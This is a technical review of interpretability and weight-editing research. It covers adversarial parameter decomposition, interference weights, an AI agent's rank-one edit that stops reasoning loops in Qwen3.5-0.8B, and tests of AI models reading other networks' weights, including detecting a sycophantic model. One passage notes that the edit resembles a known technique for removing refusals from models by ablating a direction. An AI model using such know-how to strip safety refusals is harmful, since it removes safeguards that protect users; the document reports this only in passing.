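A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full, depending on $r$. VPD treats $\Delta$, omitted from this formula, as a part with importance 0. The aim is to keep the model's output the same whatever the values of $r$.

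Requiring only that the output stay the same when all the unneeded subcomponents are removed together would be easier, but too lenient. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 3, so the model is using both.

Even a lookup table would pass the lenient test. Training could create a separate subcomponent for every text in the dataset, each giving the right output for its text, and mark only that one as important for that text. These subcomponents would have nothing to do with how the model works. They would fail the stricter test because $r$ also switches on subcomponents made for other texts, and their combined output makes the answer wrong.

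### The training objective

To compare the outputs, VPD uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities $Q$ is from another, $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the original and altered models give every word the same probability. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.5 each and the altered one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

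Write $D(r)$ for the average divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with the matrices $W'_t$. For a batch of $N$ tokens, training minimises

$$\tfrac12 D(r_{\text{worst}}) + \tfrac12 D(r_{\text{random}}) + \frac{\lambda_1}{N} \sum_c s_c + \frac{\lambda_2}{N} \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c) + \lambda_3\, \overline{\Delta^2}, \qquad s_c = \sum_t g_{c,t}^{\,p} .$$

The first term is why the method is called "adversarial". An optimiser searches for the values of $r$ that change the output most, and training then adjusts the subcomponents and the helper network to reduce that change. The second term uses random values of $r$. When the researchers trained with random values alone, an optimiser could still find removals that badly changed the output.

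An unlimited search would be too strict because of superposition. Many inactive features each contribute a little interference, which normally cancels out. An optimiser that kept only the contributions pointing in one direction could add them up into a large error, even though the model was hardly using any of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore carry the optimiser's values of $r$ over from one batch of texts to the next, so that it finds systematic faults rather than faults specific to a single text.

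The third term keeps the number of needed subcomponents small. During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4. At first, an importance of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01, which makes the early search easy. By the end, the same importance adds a penalty of 0.40, so training pushes small values to zero.

The fourth term discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. The third term is 8 both for one subcomponent that the model needs on eight tokens and for two that it needs on four tokens each. The fourth term is $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for the single subcomponent and $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for the pair, so splitting reduces this penalty. The last term, the mean squared entry of $\Delta$, keeps the unexplained remainder close to zero.

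### What the method found in a small language model

The researchers decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million weights, but not its embedding matrix. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were still in use after training. On an average token, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%. Runs that allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents all ended with 6,500 to 7,000 in use by a stricter count, so VPD did not keep splitting the model more finely when allowed more subcomponents.

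The next table compares the model's loss with different subcomponents in place. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The last column shows the point in the original training when the model reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
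| Needed ones, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The sum of the subcomponents is close to the original model, but the subcomponents marked as needed leave out much of what the model learned. The decomposition also falls short of its own standard. When an optimiser searched for 20 steps for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded subcomponents, the output diverged from the original by 0.83. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so the altered model gave almost no probability to words that were likely under the original. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness because of the interference problem, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

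The clearest new results concern attention. Leaving aside a constant and an adjustment for the distance between tokens, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ is a sum over pairs of query subcomponents $a$ and key subcomponents $b$:

$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} (v_a \cdot x_i)\,(u_a^h \cdot u_b^h)\,(v_b \cdot x_j).$$

Here $u_a^h$ is the part of the write direction that belongs to head $h$. A subcomponent can write to all six heads in a layer, so one pair can act in several heads at once.

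In the second layer, a single pair of subcomponents, one query and one key, makes heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. The model needs the query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. One head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and earlier methods would have labelled it "the" previous-token head. But removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. Editing only that one head would therefore have missed the rest of the mechanism.

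The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Changing the query subcomponent would therefore disturb two behaviours, so even these smaller units do not always have a single function.

The researchers also studied how the model closes brackets. After "< u , v" it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. They traced this prediction back to 158 subcomponents, most of them apparently specialised for closing delimiters (the second halves of pairs such as brackets and quotation marks). Attention in the second and third layers carries information about the opening bracket forward, and MLP subcomponents turn it into a prediction. Removing one down-projection subcomponent in the third layer lowered the probability of ">" to 0.243, removing one in the last layer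 lowered it to 0.158, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other delimiters, such as ")", so it still predicted that something needed closing but not which kind of bracket.

With the lenient test, the same search returned only 14 subcomponents. A second example shows why such a small set can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raise that to 0.895. But when an optimiser chose how strongly to add back the others, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a set of 150 subcomponents, it fell only to 0.443. The six can promote "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same fault affects much of the earlier work on finding circuits, which would include learned masks like the one Ge and colleagues trained on GPT-2.

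### Making every emoticon look surprised

The researchers tested whether subcomponents are useful for editing by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The characters used as eyes, such as ":" and "=", have many other uses, so always putting "o" after a colon would ruin ordinary text. The edit has to act only where the model has detected an emoticon.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's down-projection matrix that responded to the eyes of emoticons and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They chose one of them, kept its read direction $v$, and replaced its write direction $u$ with a vector pointing along the embedding $e$ of the token "o":

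$$W' = W - \left(u + \alpha \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}\right) v^{\top} .$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit needs a minus sign because this subcomponent's dot product with its input is negative at emoticons. If the dot product is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited subcomponent adds $(-2) \times (-3) = 6$ units in the direction of "o", which raises that token's score. Where the dot product is near zero, the edit adds almost nothing. This is a rank-one edit, like ROME's, but its read direction comes from the decomposition instead of the name of a subject.

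According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the edited model predicts a shocked face for all emoticons without any further training. To measure side effects, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the original and edited models on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon. They also computed it across the whole dataset, excluding tokens for which the chosen subcomponent is necessary.

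For comparison, they used LoRA to train changes to the same matrix. The training rewarded "o" after an emoticon's eyes and penalised any change in predictions for the 20 tokens on each side.

| Model trained with LoRA | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
| 947 training examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

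These comparisons account for how much each method raised the probability of "o". Ten examples provide little information about text without emoticons, which is probably why the hand edit did better than training there. With 947 examples, ordinary training was better on both measures. The hand edit therefore has an advantage only when examples are scarce or an engineer needs to know what changed.

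Even that advantage depends on how the researchers set up the test. They used the chosen subcomponent to decide which tokens counted as emoticons, both for training LoRA and for measuring success. If the subcomponent misses some emoticons, the test does not count them as failures. The experiment compared the edit only with LoRA-trained models, so it doesn't show that the subcomponent was a better place to edit than an ordinary neuron that responds to emoticons. Wang and Veitch's results with random attention heads are a reason to make that comparison.

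Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the emoticon example because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They used the first editing technique they tried. Some of the side effects may occur because the last layer still processes the edited stream, and a write direction that avoids disturbing that layer might work better. They also suggest combining the two approaches by training a LoRA change restricted to the directions of chosen subcomponents.

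### Cost, size and uniqueness

A decomposition takes a lot of compute compared with the edit it makes possible. Based on its published dimensions, the helper network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it was built to explain. Training the decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the model, and each step required several runs of the model. An engineer could reuse the result for many edits, but someone who wants only one would need far less compute to fine-tune the model with LoRA on ten examples.

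The model is also tiny by current standards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has 23 times as many weights, and this experiment doesn't show whether the same share of its subcomponents would be interpretable. The researchers expect larger models to need better optimisers and helper networks.

The objective also doesn't guarantee a single correct decomposition. The result depends on how heavily each penalty is weighted, and the researchers describe the penalties as stand-ins for a general measure of simplicity that does not yet exist. Even if different runs find a similar number of subcomponents, they may not be the same ones. Some subcomponents still seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when the dot product with the input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant said the method would have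 trouble separating circuits that a model uses on every token, because it relies on differences in when the model needs them.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

The connections between units can be misleading even when the units are well chosen. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, studies this problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. It computes the model's virtual weights, which measure the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. For example, the virtual weight from the input token "IN" to the output token "utions" is the dot product of the vector that "IN" adds to the stream and the vector that the model uses to score "utions".

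The largest of these weights from "IN" leads to "utions". After the capitals "ACETYLCHOLIN", this weight favours the ending "utions" over the correct "E". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection does not help the model predict that data. It is a side effect of superposition. The model has 4,096 tokens and a stream of only 256 numbers, so the tokens' vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and some pairs overlap by accident, like the three features in the example at the start of this section. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

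They propose two measurements for identifying them. A virtual weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. This is the more direct measurement but requires a great deal of computation. Effectiveness is a cheaper estimate of how far removal would move the output, in KL divergence:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

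Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability $p$. Suppose one virtual weight adds 4 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001, so half the variance is about 0.0008. Another adds only 1, but to a token with probability 0.3, so half the variance is 0.105. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective because it acts on a token that the model might predict.

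Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and brought "E" up to second place. Across the model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01.

The model was still hard to interpret after this. Expanding 2.9 million weights produced about 331 million virtual weights, and in a random sample, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Even after discarding everything ineffective or harmful, a researcher would have tens of millions of connections to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that solving this requires choosing better units rather than improving the filter.

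Their result shows that methods that read weights without running the model on text can mislead. For example, a vocabulary projection ranks the words a neuron favours, but the top word may be one that the neuron never helps to predict. An engineer also can't delete an interference weight on its own, because a virtual weight is a product of several matrices. Changing the vector for "IN" to remove its overlap with "utions" would also change its overlap with other tokens. Turner and colleagues expect the subcomponents found by methods such as VPD to have similar interfering connections.

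## Stopping a model's reasoning loops by editing two matrices

On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues published a repair for reasoning loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B. It needed only a direction in the residual stream and changes to two down-projection matrices, which is much less work than decomposing the whole model. GPT-6 Astra devised the repair without computing any gradients.

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of room. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, 93% of its answers on MATH-500 hit the limit. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude in place of Astra and found that every answer the unedited model did finish was correct. The score therefore depended on how often the model stopped:

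$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share finished} \times \text{accuracy of finished answers} = 6.7\% \times 100\% = 6.7\%.$$

Astra had practice problems, a Python session that held the model's weights, and a budget of 50 forward passes (each a run of the model on one batch of problems or texts). ZhiW (2026) reports in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, an analysis from UC San Diego, that the prompt named looping as a possible fault but did not say how to fix it. So, unlike in some of the other MIT experiments, Astra did not find the repair by reading weights alone. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, criticises the MIT post for presenting the two kinds of experiment together.

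### Finding the loop direction

Takehi and colleagues released complete logs, from which Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the search. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair was a piece of productive reasoning, and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning. Astra ran all eight through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. It averaged the vectors for the looping texts and for the productive texts, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one:

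$$u = \frac{m_{\text{loop}} - m_{\text{productive}}}{\lVert m_{\text{loop}} - m_{\text{productive}} \rVert}.$$

Suppose the stream had two numbers instead of 1,024, with averages of $(4, 5)$ for looping text and $(1, 1)$ for productive text. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.

The two texts in a pair share a subject, so the subject largely cancels out of the difference. What remains could reflect a cause of looping or just the repetition already in the text. Like a probe, the direction shows only that the model's activations carry information that distinguishes the texts. Astra had to change the weights to find out whether pushing along $u$ affected the loops.

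### What the edit does to a column

The MLPs in this model have 3,584 neurons, so each down-projection matrix has 3,584 columns. A column $w$ points partly along $u$, and the dot product $u^{\top}w$ measures how much. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of that part:

$$w \to w - \alpha\,(u^{\top}w)\,u .$$

For the same $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a column $w = (2, 1)$, the dot product is $u^{\top}w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the edit subtracts $2\alpha u$ from $w$.

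| $\alpha$ | Edited column | Amount along $u$ | Amount at right angles to $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | (−5.2, −8.6) | −10 | 1 |

With $\alpha = 1$ the column no longer writes anything along $u$, and with $\alpha = 6$ it writes five times as much as before in the opposite direction. For example, if the neuron's activation is 0.5 and the original column moves the stream 1 unit towards looping, the column edited with $\alpha = 6$ moves it 5 units away from looping. The column's contributions in other directions stay the same.

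The final edit used $\alpha = 6$ on 64 columns in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19, the ones that wrote the most along $u$ on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers

$$64 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 131{,}072$$

weights, or about 0.016% of the model. In the published model, 130,188 of them differ from the original, according to *A Bias in Disguise*, because some changes were too small to survive rounding. The same check found that the directions in the two layers are similar but not identical, with a cosine of 0.85 if their signs are ignored. The sign makes no difference to the edit, since $u$ appears twice in the formula.

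Despite its 131,072 changed entries, the edit is simple. Every changed column moves by a multiple of the same vector, so the change to each matrix is a rank-one edit, like ROME's:

$$\Delta W = u\,v^{\top}, \qquad v_j = -\alpha\,u^{\top}w_j ,$$

with $v_j = 0$ for the columns left alone. At a token where the neurons have activations $h$, the edit adds $(v \cdot h)\,u$ to the stream. ROME's row vector responds to the name of a subject, whereas this one responds to neurons that are especially active in loops.

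### Trials and final scores

Astra settled on the columns and the value of $\alpha$ by trial and error, testing each version on new practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| Random direction instead of $u$ | 12.5% |
| 64 columns in each layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

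Kundu gives the average batch size as 64 problems. At that size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the steps from 43% to 48% and from 48% to 55% could be due to chance. The gap between the loop direction and the random one is probably too large to be due to chance.

The random direction is still a weak control. In 1,024 dimensions, a column's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/32 of the column's length. Subtracting that component may have disturbed the model less than the real edit did, unless Astra scaled the control up to match.

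With $\alpha$ above 1, the formula makes columns that push the stream away from looping push towards it instead. Restricting the edit to the 64 columns that write the most along $u$ during loops probably helped because it avoided reversing those columns.

Astra made separate attempts with budgets of 10, 25 and 50 forward passes. Takehi and colleagues tested each result on MATH-500, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as to use a particular format.

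| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited with 10 passes | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| Edited with 25 passes | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| Edited with 50 passes | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

Mathematics scores rose sharply only when the loops stopped. The IFEval score tripled even though Astra trained only on mathematics, which makes sense if the model was also looping on IFEval prompts. But with 10 passes, the IFEval score more than doubled while most MATH-500 answers still ran to the length limit, so the two scores do not depend equally on the same loops.

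Finding the edit took much longer than applying it. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the 50-pass attempt lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service outage, and involved 80 Python runs. According to Barry, Astra found $u$ in 15 minutes but spent about 8 hours and 28 passes choosing the columns and $\alpha$. It then spent the last 17 passes retesting the edit without changing it.

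### Choosing the columns with a linear program

Barry noticed that those 8 hours went on a problem with a standard solution. Once $u$ is fixed, the only thing left to choose is $v$, which has one number per column. The push at a token with activations $h_t$ is $v \cdot h_t$. An ideal $v$ pushes strongly away from $u$ at looping tokens and hardly at all at productive ones. Both requirements are linear inequalities in $v$, so an optimiser can search for the smallest $v$ that meets them:

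$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{such that} \quad \begin{cases} v \cdot h_t \le -\delta & \text{at looping tokens,} \\ |v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon & \text{at productive tokens.} \end{cases}$$

This is a linear program, meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. (The absolute values can be rewritten in linear form.)

Suppose there are two neurons. Neuron 1 has an activation of 4 at a looping token and 1 at a productive token, while neuron 2 has an activation of 3 at both. Let $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The solution is $v = (-0.25, 0)$, which pushes by −1 at the looping token and −0.25 at the productive one. Changing neuron 2's column wouldn't help, because it would push both tokens equally.

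The solution leaves neuron 2 at exactly zero, which is typical because minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries to zero. The program therefore selects which columns to change as well as how much to change them. With thousands of real tokens, no $v$ satisfies every constraint, so Barry allowed violations but penalised them. He then kept the eight columns with the largest effect in each layer and solved the program again for those alone. That gives $8 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 16{,}384$ weights, an eighth of Astra's count, though slightly fewer changed.

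Barry tried the method with Astra's $u$ and with a direction found without an AI model's help. To find the second direction, Barry used a simple repetition detector to label tokens in Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, then took the difference between the two groups' average residual streams.

| Version | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
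| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The linear program with Astra's direction did about as well as Astra's own edit. Each solution took about a minute with a solver that Barry wrote for graphics processors, compared with more than 20 minutes for a standard solver. This comparison makes the program look a little better than it should, because Barry first had to collect and label Qwen's answers and tune the settings on 128 other problems, and both edits reused the two layers that Astra had chosen.

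The detector's direction scored about 4 points lower than Astra's on the two mathematics tests and slightly higher on IFEval. ZhiW also found that a direction from short invented texts worked substantially better than one from Qwen's real answers. This may be because a real loop differs from the reasoning before it in many ways, such as its position in the answer, while the texts in each of Astra's pairs differed in little except repetition.

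### The same push from a steering vector

Barry also reports that a steering vector does the same job as the edit. This is unsurprising, because the edit only adds a multiple of $u$ to the stream. Adding $(v \cdot h)\,u$ while the model runs, without changing $W$, would have the same effect apart from rounding. An ordinary steering vector is simpler because it adds the same amount at every token.

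ZhiW describes Astra's edit as a special case of context-dependent steering, in which the strength of the push depends on the current activations. In Astra's version, the weights of 64 existing columns determine how the strength varies. ZhiW instead trained a vector to set the strength of the push along the same $u$, which improved the results further. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the procedure resembles a known method for removing refusals from models, in which an engineer uses contrasting texts to find a direction and then removes it from the weights.

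Astra's edit depends fairly weakly on context. *A Bias in Disguise* found that the 64 neurons write 56% more along $u$ on looping answers than on finished ones in layer 15, and 42% more in layer 19. The edit therefore pushes on reasoning that is going well about two-thirds as hard as it pushes on a loop. This may be why a plain steering vector can replace it.

A permanently edited model runs on ordinary software, whereas a steering vector needs extra code to apply it. But the steering vector is easier to adjust and switch off.

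### Whether the two matrices are special

The trial with $\alpha = 1$ is the best evidence that the normal output of these two matrices helps keep the loops going. It deleted what they write along $u$, without adding any push in the opposite direction. This ablation of one direction in two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%.

But deletion was not enough. The final edit reverses the edited columns' output so that it cancels what other parts of the model write along $u$. Measurements in *A Bias in Disguise* support this explanation. On looping answers, the cosine between the residual stream and $u$ at layer 15 was 0.214 in the original model and 0.065 in the edited one. It stayed positive even with 64 columns writing strongly in the opposite direction, so much of the component along $u$ must come from elsewhere.

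None of the trials listed above tested whether the choice of layers 15 and 19 matters. The random control and both of Barry's linear programs changed the direction of the edit but kept the same layers. To test the choice of layers, someone would have to apply equally strong edits along suitable directions in other layers.

Other successful repairs of the same model are a rougher test, and they changed quite different parts of it. *A Bias in Disguise* stopped most loops with changes concentrated in layers 0 to 2, and the main part of that edit amounted to adding three fixed vectors to the stream. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.45 points by changing 1,023 values in one column of layer 23's down-projection matrix. In Kundu's replication, Claude edited only the output end of the model, partly by changing the scores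 of "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning.

So loops can be interrupted near the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the network. Editing layers 15 and 19 can push the model out of a loop, but this does not show that looping is stored there. Hase and colleagues drew the same distinction for facts, and it applies here even though Astra chose the layers by studying the fault.

The choice of weights matters when an edit is very small. In *A Bias in Disguise*, training 1,398 randomly placed weights left accuracy almost unchanged, while training 1,398 weights chosen by their gradients stopped most of the loops. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random positions worked about as well as chosen ones. An edit that covers 0.016% of a model can therefore fix this fault without precise targeting.

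### An obstacle removed, with no ability added

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the loops did not make Qwen better at mathematics. They write that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". *A Bias in Disguise* reran the edited model, which finished 67.8% of its answers and got 76.8% of those right, for a score of 52.1%. The original model finished far fewer but got all of them right in Kundu's test. Accuracy among finished answers fell because the edited model also finished harder problems.

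The clearest check is to turn off Qwen's thinking mode, which is on by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent run in which the unedited model, with thinking off, scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how answers were counted. Only 6 of its 2,000 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. An engineer could therefore have obtained about the same score as the edited model's by changing a setting. Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights", which is true and matters to someone who wants the model to reason at length.

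The size of the gain also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The original model scored 7.9% at the temperature of 0.6 used in the MIT tests. In Kundu's first test of the original model, at a temperature of 1.0, it scored 19.6% and looped less often.

The edit also slightly lowered benchmark scores when there was no reasoning loop to stop. Novaknown describes a replication by Jonathan Coletti that tested it with thinking off. The edited model scored lower than the original by 2.2 points on MATH-500 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), 1.4 on GSM8K and 1.7 on IFEval. These small losses show that the edit affects more than looping.

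As a control, Takehi and colleagues had Astra try to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Only 8.5% of its answers reached its token limit. Its MATH-500 score was 6.8% before editing and 7.0%, 7.6%, 7.7% and 7.0% after attempts with 5, 10, 25 and 50 forward passes. Astra found no edit that gave Gemma an ability it lacked. Because Gemma is a smaller and different model, this result is weaker evidence about Qwen than Qwen's own score with thinking off.

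Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra had only one attempt at each budget and that the results did not improve steadily. On IFEval, the edit made with 25 passes did worse than the one made with 10. With only one attempt per budget, the jump from 14.1% to 48.1% on MATH-500 could have come from the larger budget or from a lucky search. The final edit's score is much more certain, because Barry and *A Bias in Disguise* tested the published weights separately and both obtained more than 50%.

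## AI models as editors of other models' weights

In eight experiments, including the repair of Qwen's reasoning loops, Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read, repair or write neural networks without gradient descent. They call this weight-space programming. They say Astra works out what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and changes the weights accordingly. An agent that could do this reliably would find the weights responsible for a property and edit them in a single process.

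An agent can also find a working edit by trying many changes and keeping whichever raises the score. If it has only searched, it knows just the effects it has tested, whereas understanding the weights would let it predict what else the edit will change.

### The other MIT experiments

The table combines Honnibal's summary of what Astra could use in each experiment with the results that Maier lists.

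| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Weights as text | Right for 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Weights as text | Right for 3 of 3 |
| Name the language of a text model and find the heads that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | Right in 6 of 6 attempts, all heads found |
| Repair a network that drives a car in a physics game | 172,000 | Weights as text, one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
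| Write networks for three arcade games | 20,000 | Rules of the game | Beat the best trained network in one game |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 forward passes | Won 81% to 84% of games against small trained networks |
| Pick the sycophantic model | 270 million | Python | Failed in 4 of 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Python, attention on up to 16 texts | Right for 3 of 3 pairs |

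In the first experiment, each network saw a 10 × 10 grid through input channels that the prompt labelled "agent", "moving objects" and so on. Goedecke argues that the labels make the games easy to name. For each channel $c$ and grid cell $(x, y)$, Goedecke computed the overall size of the weights leading to the 32 units of the first layer:

$$s_{c,x,y} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} W_{c,x,y,j}^2} .$$

On a heat map of these sizes, the agent's cells in Breakout form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a much smaller model than Astra. The smaller model correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each.

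The sycophancy test is the closest to what an engineer would want to do, which is find an unwanted trait in a language model. Astra failed when it had only the weights and Python. It succeeded after the researchers let it choose texts and see the model's attention patterns on them, though not the model's output. Attention patterns are activations, so Astra needed to run the model, as most localisation methods do. Maier also notes that guessing between two models would give three right answers out of three one time in eight.

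Astra did better at finding copying heads. It worked from the middle layers of three small text models, and its list matched the measured heads exactly in all three. This is good evidence that an agent can extract a mechanism from trained weights, although Astra used a method that Elhage and colleagues had already published.

The networks that Astra wrote from scratch are evidence of a different skill, because building a network from a rule doesn't require understanding the weights that training produces. For Breakout, Astra designed a rule (compute where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and translated it into weights. The network scored 517 points, against 25 for one the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. Feedback also made a large difference in Go. Astra's network won 54% to 55% of games against the small trained networks when Astra hadn't run it, and 81% to 84%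 after 50 forward passes.

### Reading the weights or recognising the dataset

A language model can answer a question about a network correctly by reading its weights or by guessing from what people usually train. Ahmed (2026) tried to separate the two in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 as text, without tools or the names of the datasets.

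Some of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. The standard class order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Opus named the dataset with at least 90% confidence and found the split between vehicles and animals in the signs of the last layer's weights.

Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Opus found the new grouping but still assigned meanings according to the standard order, in which output 2 is a bird. Output 2 was now an aeroplane, and Opus misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. In another version, Ahmed scrambled the values within each array of weights, which broke the network. Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained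 on CIFAR-10's animal photographs.

Opus did read some things correctly. For example, it inferred from the statistics stored in one type of layer that a network had received about three training updates. Ahmed concludes that Opus combined accurate local arithmetic with prior guesses about familiar datasets. Most of these results come from single runs with Opus rather than Astra, and Ahmed didn't test editing, so they don't refute the MIT results. But they do show that a model's ability to name a network's purpose is weak evidence that it followed the network's computations.

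Size also limits how well a model can read weights without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Qwen3.5-0.8B has more than 200,000 times as many weights as the larger networks, so an agent has to analyse it with code.

### Sixteen searches by the same agent

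Hu and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested how consistently Astra finds useful edits. They ran 16 searches over seven benchmarks on two Qwen3.5 models, one with 0.8 billion weights and the other with 9 billion. Each search allowed 50 requests to run the model.

Astra kept the original weights in six searches. This was sound judgement, because the edits it rejected changed final test scores by about one percentage point or less in either direction. Some of these edits had looked excellent during the search. One raised the larger model's mathematics score by 29.69 points on practice problems but lowered it by 0.35 points on MATH-500, where the model already scored 97.7%.

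Such gaps arise partly because an agent picks the best of many noisy results. Suppose 20 edits have no effect on a model that solves half its problems. If the agent tests each edit on 64 problems, the best will typically score about 62% by chance. Retesting that edit on new problems removes this bias.

Three of the searches aimed to improve the smaller model's mathematics, and all three edited the same matrix, the down-projection of layer 23. The first changed 1,023 weights in one column and gained 29.45 points on MATH-500. The second changed about 1.04 million weights and gained 5.00 points, and the third changed about 1.98 million and gained 27.30. So neither the matrix nor the number of changed weights determined the gain.

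The agreement on one matrix may not mean that the fault was located there. Layer 23 is the model's last layer, and no later layer processes its output, so it is a convenient place to change which words the model favours, whatever the cause of the fault. Astra had chosen layers 15 and 19 for the MIT repair of the same model. A preference for the output end also appears in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), where Astra changed the final layer of image classifiers in 291 of 292 editing sessions and Opus did so in 296 of 308. The edited classifiers were 3 to 4 points less accurate on the full test sets than the unedited ones.

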